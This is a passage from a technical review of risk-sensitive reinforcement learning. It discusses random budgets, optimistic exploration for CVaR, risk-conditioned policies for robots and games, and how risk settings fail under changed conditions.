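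The comparison with the other learning method also leaves the effect of random budgets unclear. In the published pseudocode, the comparison method relabels its data for every budget but starts each episode from $\eta$. It therefore differs from Kim and Min's method in two ways at once, with neither the random budgets nor the split into a tail value and a tail probability. However, the appendix lists the spread schedule among the settings shared by both methods. If the comparison method did use random budgets, the learning curves can't show their effect.

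In the abstract on the conference website, Kim and Min attribute the efficiency to the recursive value function, but in the paper's abstract they name random budgets as a second key innovation. A convincing test of each one's contribution would give both learning methods the same pretraining, run each with and without random budgets, and report the CVaR for all four combinations.

### Random limits on expected cost

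Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) drew a random budget for each episode before Kim and Min did. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, they trained an agent to maximise reward while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below the budget. The budget is an input to the policy, so the operator can change it after training. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the budget for the next step.

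When the limit lies between the expected costs of two options, the agent may choose between them at random. Suppose one option has an expected cost of 0, the other has an expected cost of 0.4 and a higher reward, and the limit is 0.1. The agent takes the second option a quarter of the time, so its average cost equals the limit. The limit therefore applies to the average over episodes and does not restrict the tail of the cost distribution.

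Carrara and colleagues draw the starting limit uniformly from the whole permitted range and keep this distribution wide because a policy that accepts any limit needs data for all of them. Kim and Min's agent needs a good policy for only one risk level, so their distribution narrows around that target.

The test environment was a maze with two corridors, a risky one with high rewards and high costs and a safe one with low rewards and no cost. The best reward in each corridor was at the far end, so the agent had to explore a long way to find it. An agent that explored by maximising reward alone gathered nearly all its data in the risky corridor, and the policy trained on that data did badly when the limit was low. With random limits, the agent explored both corridors, and the resulting policy did well across the whole range of limits.

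In the corridors, the reward-seeking agent never learned how to be safe. This is the reverse of blindness to success, the problem in Greenberg and colleagues' maze, where the cautious agent learned nothing from its successes. Random settings help with both problems, which is a better argument for them than the idea that cautious agents just need to take more risks.

Even with good coverage, the agent did not always stay within its limits. Carrara and colleagues also trained it on a simulated telephone booking system, where it stayed within every limit, and on a two-lane road, where cost measured the share of time spent on the wrong side. With a limit of 0 on the road, the average cost was about 0.1. They suggest that the agent underestimated its costs, either because it learned from sampled transitions or because a neural network only approximates the true values. They also prove that the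 method's update lacks the property that normally guarantees convergence, although training converged in their experiments.

### Moving from bold to cautious

A training procedure can also pass through the risk levels in a fixed order. In *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Kim and Yun (2022) start with an agent that ranks actions by the best quarter of their estimated returns, then widen the range until the agent uses the whole distribution. To produce a cautious agent, they then remove the upper quantiles until only the worst quarter is left ($q = 0.25$). Their schedule starts with a risk-seeking agent, whereas Greenberg and colleagues' starts with a risk-neutral one.

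The tests covered eight battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft, in which several agents have to cooperate, with five training runs for each. The schedule raised the cautious agents' final win rate in seven scenarios, and in the eighth they never won with or without it. Risk-neutral agents did better with the schedule in six scenarios and slightly worse in two. The largest gain was in a difficult scenario called MMM2, where the schedule raised the cautious agents' win rate from 0.2% to 60.7%.

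These win rates show that the agents learned to play better, but they don't measure whether the agents' worst games became less bad. The improvement is also surprisingly large, given that the schedule took at most 50,000 of 8 million training steps. Oh and colleagues tried three schedule lengths, and in one scenario longer schedules gave worse results, so an operator would probably have to tune the length for each task.

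In *Pitfall of Optimism* (2023), Cho and colleagues instead proposed drawing the risk criterion at random throughout training. One argument for this is that an agent that always judges actions by the best part of their return distributions will favour actions with highly variable returns. If the variation comes from the environment, more experience will not reduce it, and the agent can keep choosing these actions long after it has learned what it needs to about them. An agent whose criterion changes at random will sometimes favour these actions and sometimes avoid them. Oh and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern, since agents that stayed risk-seeking throughout failed in every scenario.

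An agent could instead measure its uncertainty and explore where that uncertainty is greatest. In *Weight a moment* (2026), Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov combine risk-aware exploration with Bayesian estimates, which quantify the agent's uncertainty about the return distribution separately from the randomness in the returns.

### Optimism about the tail

Optimistic methods keep the risk level fixed and change the agent's estimates of unfamiliar actions. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2020), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, do this with the cumulative distribution $F$, which gives the probability of a return of $x$ or less. For every $x$ below the highest possible return, the agent replaces $F(x)$ with

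$$\tilde F(x) = \Big(F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)^+$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has tried the action in that state and $c$ sets the amount of optimism. This takes probability from the worst returns and gives it to the best one.

Suppose an action has the same return distribution as the earlier risky policy: −40, 0 and 15 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Assume that 15 is the highest possible return, $c = 0.5$, and the agent's estimate of the distribution is already correct. After 4 tries the reduction is 0.25, which removes both bad outcomes, so the optimistic CVaR at $q = 0.10$ is 15. After 100 tries the reduction is 0.05, which removes only the −40, so the CVaR is 0. After 10,000 tries the reduction is 0.005 and the CVaR is −18, close to the true −20. A cautious agent tries unfamiliar actions because its optimistic estimates at first leave out their worst outcomes. CVaR-UCBVI's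 exploration bonus has a similar effect.

Keramati and colleagues prove that the estimates for a fixed policy are optimistic with high probability if $c$ is large enough. The required value does not depend on $q$, but it is quite large. For 25 states and a 95% guarantee, $c$ must be about 21, which removes the entire estimated distribution until the agent has tried an action more than 440 times. In their experiments, they selected $c$ from a few values. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) later adapted the same shift to another risk measure, entropic risk.

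Keramati and colleagues compared the method with epsilon-greedy exploration at $q = 0.25$, using ten runs each. In one task, the agent can end the episode at any point by replacing a machine, but it has to continue through a chain of 25 states to reach the decision that matters. An agent that chose at random would reach the last state about once in 17 million episodes. The optimistic agent quickly reached the optimal CVaR. It also learned faster than the epsilon-greedy agent in a simulation of HIV treatment. In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the researchers tuned the settings on one patient and tested them on three others. The optimistic agent did at least as well as the epsilon-greedy one.

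McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply optimism to an agent with a limit on the CVaR of its cost. Their method, ORAC, trains several networks to estimate the same quantities and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. During training, it shifts each action towards one with a high optimistic estimate of reward and a low optimistic estimate of the cost's CVaR. The weight on cost is

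$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (L - \hat C)\big)$$

where $L$ is the limit, $\hat C$ is the optimistic estimate of the cost's CVaR, and $\lambda$ is the price of cost that the agent has learned so far. With $\lambda = 3$ and a limit of 10, an estimate of 8 gives a weight of 1 and an estimate of 12 gives a weight of 5. The agent therefore explores boldly where it believes it has room to spare.

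They tested ORAC in a version of Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze, with a cost limit of 5 at $q = 0.05$. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, so its average cost is below the limit but its tail cost is far above it. The long path always costs 4. The table shows how many of ten runs learned the long path.

| Chance of a guard | Risk-neutral agent | Cautious agent | Cautious agent with ORAC |
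|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

This is fairly clear evidence that better exploration can help a cautious agent succeed. However, agents in early experiments became stuck in a corner of the maze, so McCarthy and colleagues added a small reward there to encourage them to explore the long path. The comparison is still fair because all the agents received the reward, but a real task might not provide one.

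The results in larger simulations were less decisive. In a navigation task with a limit of 10 on the cost's CVaR at $q = 0.5$, the agent earned a reward of 34.2 with ORAC and 33.8 without it, and stayed within the limit in both cases. In a harder task at the same risk level, ORAC lowered the CVaR from 11.9 to 9.6 but also slightly reduced the reward. At $q = 0.25$ in that task, ORAC increased the reward but raised the CVaR from 11.4 to 12.7, further above the limit. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

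For the larger simulations, both agents also used a 2024 method by Kim, Cho and others that resembles two-way exploration. According to McCarthy and colleagues, it draws the threshold in the CVaR formula from a probability distribution, trains a policy that takes the threshold as an input, and adjusts the distribution towards thresholds that work well. Kim and Min set the spread of their distribution by a schedule, whereas here the distribution is learned. In the navigation task, the method reduced the cautious agent's tail cost from 14.3 to 9.0. But it never found the solution in the guarded maze, so random thresholds evidently do not solve the exploration problem on their own. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this failure to the extra difficulty of the optimisation.

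Some evidence favours pessimism. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) reports that moderately pessimistic objectives, which give extra weight to episodes that go badly, improved exploration in six simulated safety tasks. Without a cost limit, they could both reduce cost and raise reward. This need not contradict the maze results. When failures differ, an agent can learn what to correct by concentrating on them. In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, most of the worst episodes had the same return, so the agent could learn nothing from comparing them.

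### Failures during training

A bold setting in training leads to the outcomes the operator wants the finished agent to avoid. In the two-step example, an operator who chose $q = 0.2$ wants an agent that never gambles. With a spread of 10, the agent gambles in 23% of training episodes and loses the gamble in about 4.5% of them. A lost gamble in a simulator wastes computing time, but one on a physical robot or in a hospital ward could cause harm. All the experiments described here used simulations or games.

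Low budgets aren't necessarily safe either, because an agent that cannot fall short is indifferent between its actions, including dangerous ones. Kim and Min's normal distribution has no lower or upper limit. In the grid world, the starting budget was random for 6,000 of 15,000 episodes.

The total number of failures also depends on how long the agent takes to learn. Keramati and colleagues found that, in the diabetes simulation, the three test patients experienced a severe medical condition in 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% of training episodes with epsilon-greedy exploration, and in 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% with optimism. The optimistic agent was more likely to try unfamiliar doses, but it learned a safe policy sooner. The researchers call the lower rates a side benefit and distinguish their work from safe exploration, which tries to avoid very poor outcomes throughout learning. They recommend the method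 for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. McCarthy and colleagues likewise state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

An operator who has to train on a real system could cap the starting budget. In the two-step example, a cap of 7.5 would stop the agent from gambling on purpose. It would then learn about the gamble only through random actions, which carry the same one-in-five chance of a −10.

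## Training one policy to accept many risk settings

Carrara and colleagues drew random cost limits during training so that a single policy could follow whichever limit the operator chose later. The same method works for a risk level or a tail-risk budget. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a setting and gives it to the policy as an input alongside the state. The setting stays fixed until the episode ends, and training covers the whole range over many episodes. The result is called a risk-conditioned policy, and the operator supplies its setting after training.

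The value function also needs the risk setting as an input, because the setting affects what the agent will do next, and the value of a situation depends on that. For example, the expected return for a robot in front of a narrow gap depends on whether it will squeeze through or turn round.

Four tests show whether such a policy is useful to an operator. The policy should act more cautiously when the operator chooses a more cautious setting. The range of settings should produce more than one or two distinct behaviours. The loss in mean return should be reasonable for the protection it provides. The policy should also behave properly at settings absent from training.

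### A robot that takes its risk level as an input

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021), Choi, Dance and colleagues trained a wheeled robot in simulation to pass a series of waypoints without hitting anything. The robot earns reward for moving towards the next waypoint and for reaching the goal, and loses 10 points for a collision. For each episode, the training program draws the risk setting $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it fixed.

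The robot uses two neural networks, both of which receive $q$. One estimates quantiles of the remaining return, and the other learns to choose actions for which the CVaR of that return at level $q$ is high. This is fixed-level choice, so $q$ applies to the next decision and not to whole runs.

Choi and colleagues compared two ways of reusing stored experience: keeping the $q$ under which the robot collected it, or drawing a new $q$ at each reuse, which is valid because the environment does not react to $q$. Drawing a new $q$ worked better. In a comparison that covered CVaR and a second risk measure, it cut collisions per episode from 0.95 to 0.64 when the robot could see only a narrow area ahead, and from 0.44 to 0.26 when it had sparse sensor readings all round.

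The next table gives averages for the better version, over 500 episodes in 50 simulated environments that were new to the robot.

| $q$ | Collisions, narrow view | Reward, narrow view | Collisions, sparse readings | Reward, sparse readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 403.9 | 0.19 | 487.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 451.3 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 452.0 | 0.42 | 507.6 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 458.8 | 0.55 | 505.2 |

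With sparse readings, the setting works as an operator would hope. Lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.25 removes about two thirds of the collisions and reduces the reward by about 3%. Lowering it only to 0.5 removes nearly half of the collisions without reducing the reward.

With the narrow view, lowering $q$ below about 0.5 does not measurably reduce collisions. Going from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the reward by 10%, and collisions rise slightly. The rise may be chance, since the average of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.09.

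Training a separate agent for each risk level did not make collisions follow the risk level more reliably. Choi and colleagues trained separate agents for $q = 0.25$ and $q = 0.75$, and the supposedly more cautious agent had more collisions in both sensor conditions (1.05 against 0.72 with the narrow view). Separately trained agents can differ by chance, whereas all the settings of one conditioned policy come from the same training run. That may be why collisions followed the risk setting more consistently in the conditioned policy, although the comparison appears to rest on one training run per agent.

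They also tried a risk-neutral policy that took the size of the collision penalty as its adjustable input. Doubling the penalty reduced collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 with sparse readings, but only from 1.60 to 1.58 with the narrow view.

The researchers then put the trained policy on a real robot and sent it once in each direction along a 53.7-metre office course. It took 221 seconds in total at both $q = 0.25$ and $q = 0.75$, with no collisions at $q = 0.25$ and one at $q = 0.75$. The agent trained only for $q = 0.25$ needed 269 seconds. Two runs per setting are far too few to measure a collision rate, but they suggest that the cautious setting didn't slow the conditioned robot down.

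Training covers the whole range of $q$, so every level in these tests lies inside the training range. But a uniform draw puts only one episode in twenty below $q = 0.05$, where learning needs the most data and where an operator worried about rare disasters would probably set the level. The lowest level tested was 0.25. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Yoo and colleagues extended the method in 2024 with a separate network that proposes a diverse set of risk measures for training.

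### When caution means refusing

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the four-legged robot ANYmal a risk parameter as part of the operator's command. The parameter determines how the robot weighs its estimated distribution of returns, and the operator can change it while the robot is walking. When the operator commands the robot to walk up a large step, it does not follow the command at a risk-averse setting but does at a risk-seeking one.

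The risk setting has the expected effect, but caution has an unusual drawback here. The wheeled robot gave up some reward, while this one doesn't carry out the command. An operator's direction of travel and risk setting can conflict, and at the cautious end of the range the robot follows the risk setting. The operator presumably wants this in front of a dangerous step, but it would be less welcome if the robot misjudged a safe one.

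The researchers tried steps of several heights, which is a good way to examine such a setting. The height at which the robot starts to refuse measures its caution in centimetres, and an operator can check whether that height rises steadily as the setting becomes bolder.

### A sweep across the whole range

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* tested many more settings, on a small problem with values stored in a table. Its agent tracks the residual budget $y$, so $q$ here refers to static CVaR.

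The work starts from a difficulty with episodes that never end. The recursion of Bäuerle and Ott counts the shortfall only at the end. Without an end, it has a useless solution: starting from any table of bounded values, repeated updates drive every entry towards zero. The remedy gives the agent a reward at each step for the change in its shortfall so far:

$$(y)^+ - (y - r)^+$$

Without discounting, this equals the adjusted reward in return capping. A robot that loses 1 point per move and starts with a budget of −12 receives no penalty for its first 12 moves, because its return can drop to −12 before there is any shortfall. From the thirteenth move on, it is penalised 1 point per move.

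In the experiment, a robot crosses a map to reach a goal. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and its moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. The Q-learning version draws a starting budget for each episode uniformly from a grid of 5,000 budgets and, after every move, updates its values for all of them. The researchers repeated the training ten times. For each of a series of risk levels from 0.01 to 1, they then searched for the best starting budget and ran the resulting policy 10,000 times.

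As $q$ fell, the bad tail of the returns shrank and the robot entered fewer craters. At small $q$, its CVaR was also higher than the risk-neutral policy's at the same level. This is the clearest evidence so far that a risk setting can work in the intended direction over its whole range, but the problem was tiny and the test conditions matched the training conditions exactly.

The crater count is discounted, so a crater late in the run counts for less than an early one. The returns use the same discount, which means the agent can improve its CVaR by postponing a risk as well as by avoiding it. An operator who cares equally about every crater would want the undiscounted count.

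As with CVaR-UCBVI, rounding the budget to a grid matters most at small $q$. With grid spacing $w$, the guarantee allows a loss in CVaR of up to

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{w}{q}$$

For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $w = 0.01$, that is 0.19 at $q = 1$ and 3.8 at $q = 0.05$.

### A continuous setting with three positions

The crater robot changed its route somewhere between $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$. Above that range it took a corridor along the bottom of the map, and below that range it took a longer, safer route. Within the range, the Q-learning results varied more between training runs and differed slightly from the results computed with known probabilities.

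The example with a first reward of 0 or 10 shows why both things happen at the same place. The agent's second choice is between a sure 4 and a gamble that yields 12 or −10, and its best policy changes only at $q = 0.275$ and $q = 0.775$.

| $q$ | Best policy | Mean return | Chance of a return of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.275 | always take the sure 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.275 to 0.775 | gamble after a 0 only | 10.8 | 10% |
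| above 0.775 | always gamble | 12.6 | 20% |

An operator can lower $q$ from 0.7 to 0.3 with no effect, but lowering it from 0.28 to 0.27 removes a 10% chance of ending at −10 and reduces the mean return by 1.8.

At a setting of exactly 0.275, the first two policies both have a CVaR of 4, so the agent is indifferent between them, although the operator may care a great deal which one it follows. Near that setting, small errors in the learned values can change which policy the agent chooses, so agents from different training runs can behave differently at the same setting. This is probably what happened to the crater robot.

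Tasks with more decisions usually have more switching points, with smaller steps between them, but a continuous input does not guarantee this. Finding out how many distinct behaviours a setting produces requires running the agent at closely spaced values and checking where its behaviour changes.

Averages over several training runs can hide the steps. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, tested each of 30 trained agents at several risk levels on a four-by-four grid. One corner of the grid gives a reward of 1 and another gives 3, but the squares next to the second corner give −2 half the time. The agents went to the safe corner at low $q$, and the share of episodes ending in the risky corner increased with $q$.

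With a discount factor of 0.997, the safe corner is worth 0.994, and the risky one is worth 2.982 or 0.988 with equal chance. The safe corner therefore has the higher CVaR for every $q$ up to 0.5, but only by 0.006. A perfect agent would switch once from the safe corner to the risky one, just above 0.5. The average over 30 agents can increase gradually if each agent switches abruptly at a slightly different level.

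### Asking for a particular return

The agent in that experiment, DηN (pronounced "din"), combines the quantile method for learning return distributions with a record of past rewards that Ávila Pires and colleagues call the stock, $c$. The stock is the negative of the residual budget, so it starts at $-\eta$.

The agent chooses the action with the highest average of $f(c + G)$, where $G$ is the return still to come and $f$ is a function the designer fixes before training. With $f(x) = \min(x, 0)$, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below $\eta$, as in the earlier methods. With $f(x) = -|x|$, it aims for a return of exactly $\eta$, and exceeding $\eta$ is as bad as falling short by the same amount.

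The training program draws the starting stock uniformly from a range, which the researchers describe as essential. They first tested the exact-return version on a grid where one corner gives a reward of 2 per visit and another gives a reward of −1. For requested returns between −8 and 7, the average error never exceeded 0.15. In a second grid, with heavy discounting ($\gamma = 0.5$) and only a positive reward, the agent matched its targets by choosing when to collect the reward.

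The harder test used the Atari game Pong, in which the agent learns from images of the screen. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the table gives averages over 12 training runs. The agent's starting stock specified the requested discounted score.

| Requested | Obtained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.97 |

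A request for −4 asks the agent to lose on purpose, so these settings have nothing to do with caution. But they show that a single network can follow a target given in units of reward in a fairly complicated task, quite precisely over most of the range.

The failure at 4 matters for the fourth test. During training, the starting stock ranged from −9 to 9, so a request for 4 was well inside the sampled range. Ávila Pires and colleagues conjecture that the agent had too little experience of games that went well enough. Even when training includes high requests, the agent may come near them in very few episodes. An operator couldn't tell from the score of 2.26 alone whether 4 was impossible or the agent just hadn't learned to reach it.

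The results also depended on relabelling stored play with new starting stocks. The researchers could not reproduce the scores without this step.

The games also had to be shortened from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With the discount factor used, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by about 0.32, and one scored after a minute changes it by 0.07. In a long game, an agent that controls its discounted return soon has almost no influence left over it, whatever setting the operator has chosen.

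### Errors that the setting cannot correct

In the risk-averse grid, some of DηN's episodes ended with a return of 0, which is worse than going to either corner at any risk level. The problem started with the search that turns $q$ into a starting budget, which uses learned estimates. If these are slightly wrong, the agent may estimate that none of its actions can fall short of the chosen budget. All actions then look equally good, so it moves at random. Each step divides the residual budget by $\gamma$, which increases it until no return can reach it.

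Errors can also reduce the mean return. In another grid, Ávila Pires and colleagues reversed the objective so that the agent maximised the average of its *best* returns. At a setting close to risk-neutral, the mean return was 2.6, although about 2.99 was possible. They attributed the shortfall to errors in choosing the starting budget.

At the boldest setting, the same agent ended with nothing in only about 3% of episodes, although the riskiest path pays nothing in one episode out of eight. Once the first gamble had failed, the agent could no longer reach its very high target. Every action was then equally good by its objective, so it moved at random, which often took it off the risky path. An observer might have mistaken this for prudence.

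In another experiment with DηN, the agent had to reach an exit quickly while keeping its penalties within an allowance. The shortest route took 3 steps and incurred penalties of 5.98, while another took 5 steps and incurred none. An allowance of 6 or 7 is therefore enough for the short route. With an allowance of 7, the agent often took that route and averaged 3.4 steps. It rarely did so with an allowance of 6, averaging 4.9 steps, because small errors in its estimates had used up the margin of 0.02.

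The researchers then made the agent's penalty for exceeding the allowance ten times heavier. The average at an allowance of 7 rose to 6.0 steps, although the change should hardly affect an agent with accurate estimates. The penalty, which a designer chooses before training, had made the agent more cautious at the same setting. An operator who switched to the second agent and kept the allowance at 7 could not tell from that number that the agent's behaviour had changed.

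### Limits the agent never practised

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few papers to directly test settings that were not used in training. The setting is a limit $d$ on a safety cost that the designer defines separately from the task. The agent tracks how much of the limit remains, which starts at $d$ and shrinks with every cost. Once the remainder is below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every step. The method changes only the environment, so it can be combined with most learning algorithms.

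The aim is to respect the limit in every episode, which is much stricter than keeping the average cost or its CVaR within bounds. Raising $d$ always loosens the constraint. Any behaviour that keeps the cost below 40 also keeps it below 80, so a perfect agent can never do worse at its task when the operator raises the limit. The same guarantee does not hold for a tail-risk budget on the return.

In simulation, Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a limit of 60 and ran them with limits of 40 and 80. Performance was similar to that of policies trained specifically for those limits, although a few episodes exceeded them. The single-limit policies therefore partly passed the fourth test, for limits a third above and below their training limit. Policies trained with limits drawn uniformly between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better, but their training range already covered 40 and 80.

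Some transfer occurs because an agent that starts with a limit of 60 has 40 remaining at some point in many of its episodes, and so learns how to act with that amount. It has no such experience with 80. When costs only accumulate, an agent trained from a high starting limit will usually learn about lower ones too, though perhaps only in the situations that occur late in an episode.

Telling the agent how much of its allowance remains can improve its performance as well as its safety. Without this input, the agent in a double-pendulum task left much of its allowance unused and performed worse. Removing the input made little difference in a simpler pendulum task, where the test episodes all began in nearly the same position, so the remaining allowance at any given time varied little between episodes.

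In theory, the method keeps every episode safe if the penalty is infinitely large, but in practice the penalty is finite. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, while raising it to 10,000 or more produced extra violations, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. In a more complex navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the limit. Task performance in most episodes was about the same as with a method that limited only the average cost, but in a few the agent gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered the mean. The method does not prevent violations during training.

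### Choosing among fixed policies

A conditioned policy can only be cautious about things that its rewards or costs included during training. If a new hazard appears afterwards, lowering $q$ does not tell the agent where it is. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, handle this case with a library of fixed policies. The designer trains each one for a different goal, with no aversion to risk, and the operator describes the hazard and chooses a weight $c \ge 0$ at deployment. (This $c$ has nothing to do with the stock.)

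At each step, the system scores every policy $j$ in the library and every action $a$:

$$Q_j(s,a) - c\,\rho_j$$

Here $Q_j(s,a)$ is the expected return on the new task from taking action $a$ and then following policy $j$, and $\rho_j$ is a penalty based on how much time policy $j$ spends in the hazardous area. The system takes the action with the highest score and repeats the calculation at the next step, so one route can combine parts of several policies.

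Suppose one policy has a value of 10 and a risk of 0.5, and another has a value of 7 and a risk of 0.2. The first scores higher when $c$ is below 10, and the second scores higher when $c$ is above 10. With two policies, there is only one switching point in any one state, however finely the operator can adjust $c$. The number of useful settings depends on the size and variety of the policy library.

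The penalty $\rho_j$ is also the same in every state. It reflects the policy's typical run from the start, so the system still penalises a policy for a hazard the agent has already passed. A route that combines several policies can be riskier than any of them, so Chehade and colleagues do not claim that their method keeps the risk below a chosen limit.

In a simulated navigation task with a hazard that appeared only after training, the method reduced the share of episodes in which the agent hit it from 50.2% to 20.9%. For a two-jointed robot arm with new goals and danger zones, the method reduced the failure rate from 85% to 26%.

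In a separate comparison, an agent trained for about 40 minutes on the new task itself reached the goal in 99.7% of episodes and hit the hazard in 24%, well above its target of 10%. With $c$ set to a million, which made it very cautious, TRAM hit the hazard in only 8.6% of episodes but reached the goal in just 10%. Its low hit rate may be a poor measure of how well it avoids hazards, because an agent that rarely reaches the goal has fewer occasions to hit something on the way. Smaller values of $c$ led to more successes and more hits.

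The weight has no natural scale, and an operator could hardly have guessed that a million was the value to try. The theoretical guarantee is also weakest where the operator asks for most caution, because the error it allows grows in proportion to $c$. On the fourth test, no value of $c$ is outside the training range, because the designer does not train the policies on $c$. The risk is instead that the library contains no suitable behaviour.

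*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) also uses separate policies, each trained at a different risk level, but a bandit algorithm rather than the operator chooses among them while the robot walks. The algorithm tries several policies and gradually favours those that work best. In one ramp experiment, it was mostly choosing a single policy after about 2,000 time steps, or roughly a minute. This is quick compared with retraining, but long enough for a robot to fall many times.

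### Setting $q$ or setting $\eta$

For an agent that carries a residual budget, the operator can choose $q$ and let the system find the best starting budget, or choose $\eta$ directly. These settings produce different behaviour in the two-step example. When the operator sets $\eta$ by hand, the agent acts as follows.

| $\eta$ | After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
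| −20 | indifferent | indifferent |
| −5 | sure 4 | indifferent |
| 4 | sure 4 | sure 4 |
| 12 | gamble | sure 4 |
| 20 | gamble | gamble |

The agent is most careful when $\eta$ is between 0 and 7.5, and less careful above or below that range. If an operator wants more caution than $\eta = 4$ provides and therefore lowers it to −5, the agent may gamble after a first reward of 10. The worst possible return is then 0, which still meets the operator's setting because it is above −5.

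An operator who sets $q$ cannot end up in the first two rows. For any $q$ below 1, the search selects a budget between 4 and 22. Apart from ties, lowering $q$ never raises the budget, so the setting always works in the same direction if the agent's values are accurate.

The risk level also has the same effect when the units of reward change. Suppose the designer doubles every reward, so the first reward is 0 or 20 and the second choice is between a sure 8 and a gamble on 24 or −20. An agent retrained on these rewards behaves as before at $q = 0.5$, but at $\eta = 12$ it behaves as it used to at $\eta = 6$ and never gambles.

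Setting $\eta$ has its own advantages. It needs no search, so the agent cannot start with the kind of badly chosen budget that made DηN wander, although errors in its value estimates can still make its actions look similarly good. After every episode, the operator can see whether, and by how much, the return fell below $\eta$, whereas checking a CVaR at $q = 0.05$ takes hundreds of episodes because only the worst one in twenty counts. An operator who already has a natural threshold can enter it directly.

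A system could show both. The search already finds the best $\eta$ for each $q$, and test runs can provide the mean return and the chance of a very bad one. At $q = 0.3$ in the example, the display would show a budget of 12, a mean return of 10.8 and a one-in-ten chance of ending at −10. It could also mark 0.275 and 0.775 on the scale to show the operator that there are only three positions to choose from.

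## Where a risk setting stops controlling caution

A display of returns and bad outcomes for each setting shows only how the agent performed under test conditions. It can mislead an operator if the agent is later used in different conditions or if its reward leaves out part of the harm. In such cases, lowering $q$ may not make the agent safer, and in some experiments it made the agent less safe.

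### When conditions change

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) studied a small grid world in which an agent must get past lava while the wind sometimes turns it. They computed action values for a light south wind, which turns the agent with probability 0.25. The agent chose its actions by CVaR, at levels of $q$ spaced 0.1 apart. They ran 100 episodes at each level, in this wind and in three others.

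| Wind | Best level | Failures at the best level | Average over all levels | Failures at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (as in training) | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

(The paper's text swaps the best levels for the north and east winds.) In the training wind, the agent never failed at any level, so the 0.4 in the first row is arbitrary. Testing the agent there would have given an operator no basis for choosing a level.

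Schubert and colleagues conclude that no fixed level suits every wind, but the table is weak evidence for this. Suppose the level made no difference, and the agent had a 27% chance of failing each episode in the north wind. With 100 independent episodes at each of ten levels, the best and worst results would still differ by about 14 percentage points on average. The actual gap was 11 points, and the gaps for the other two winds are also no larger than chance would produce. The change of wind clearly mattered, though. Even at the best level, the agent failed in about a third of episodes in the east wind, so no value of $q$ could restore the safety it had in training.

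The experiments with simulated robots are a better example. The friction of the feet and the mass of the body varied by up to 20% between episodes, and the robots could not observe either directly. Reward was higher with $q = 0.25$ than with $q = 0.75$ on a four-legged robot, but lower on a one-legged hopper, so an operator who reused the better setting from one robot on the other would have chosen the worse one.

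### Letting the agent choose its own level

The remedy, Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), replaces the fixed level with one that depends on how familiar the current state is. It uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output in the states the agent visits. The prediction error is therefore small in familiar states and tends to be large in new ones. ARA divides the error by its running average to get $u$, and sets

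$$q = e^{-u}$$

The level $q$ is close to 1 in a completely familiar state, about 0.37 in a state with average error, and 0.05 in a state with three times the average error.

On the four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of any fixed risk level. On the hopper, it did about as well as the best fixed level. In a harder walking task with obstacles, ARA fell less often than every alternative throughout training. Its failure rate was eventually a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of a fixed cautious agent's, which implies that fixed caution led to more falls than no caution. Fixed levels of 0.5 and 0.75 earned somewhat more reward than ARA in that task.

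ARA uses unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. Schubert and colleagues argue that an agent trained to avoid failures rarely visits the states around them, so those states remain unfamiliar. But a harmless new floor covering would also make the agent more cautious. Because the error depends only on what the agent observes, a slippery floor that looks normal would lower $q$ only after the robot started moving unusually.

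The operator also loses the ability to set a risk level, because the designer's choice of curve now determines how cautious the agent is. That choice matters a great deal. When Schubert and colleagues tried two other curves, $1-u$ and $1-u^2$, the four-legged robot hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps under varying conditions. An operator may find a curve harder to judge than a level.

As a compromise, the operator could set a maximum $q$, which the system could lower but never raise. The operator would still control the boldest permitted behaviour. This would be safe only if a lower $q$ reliably made the agent safer.

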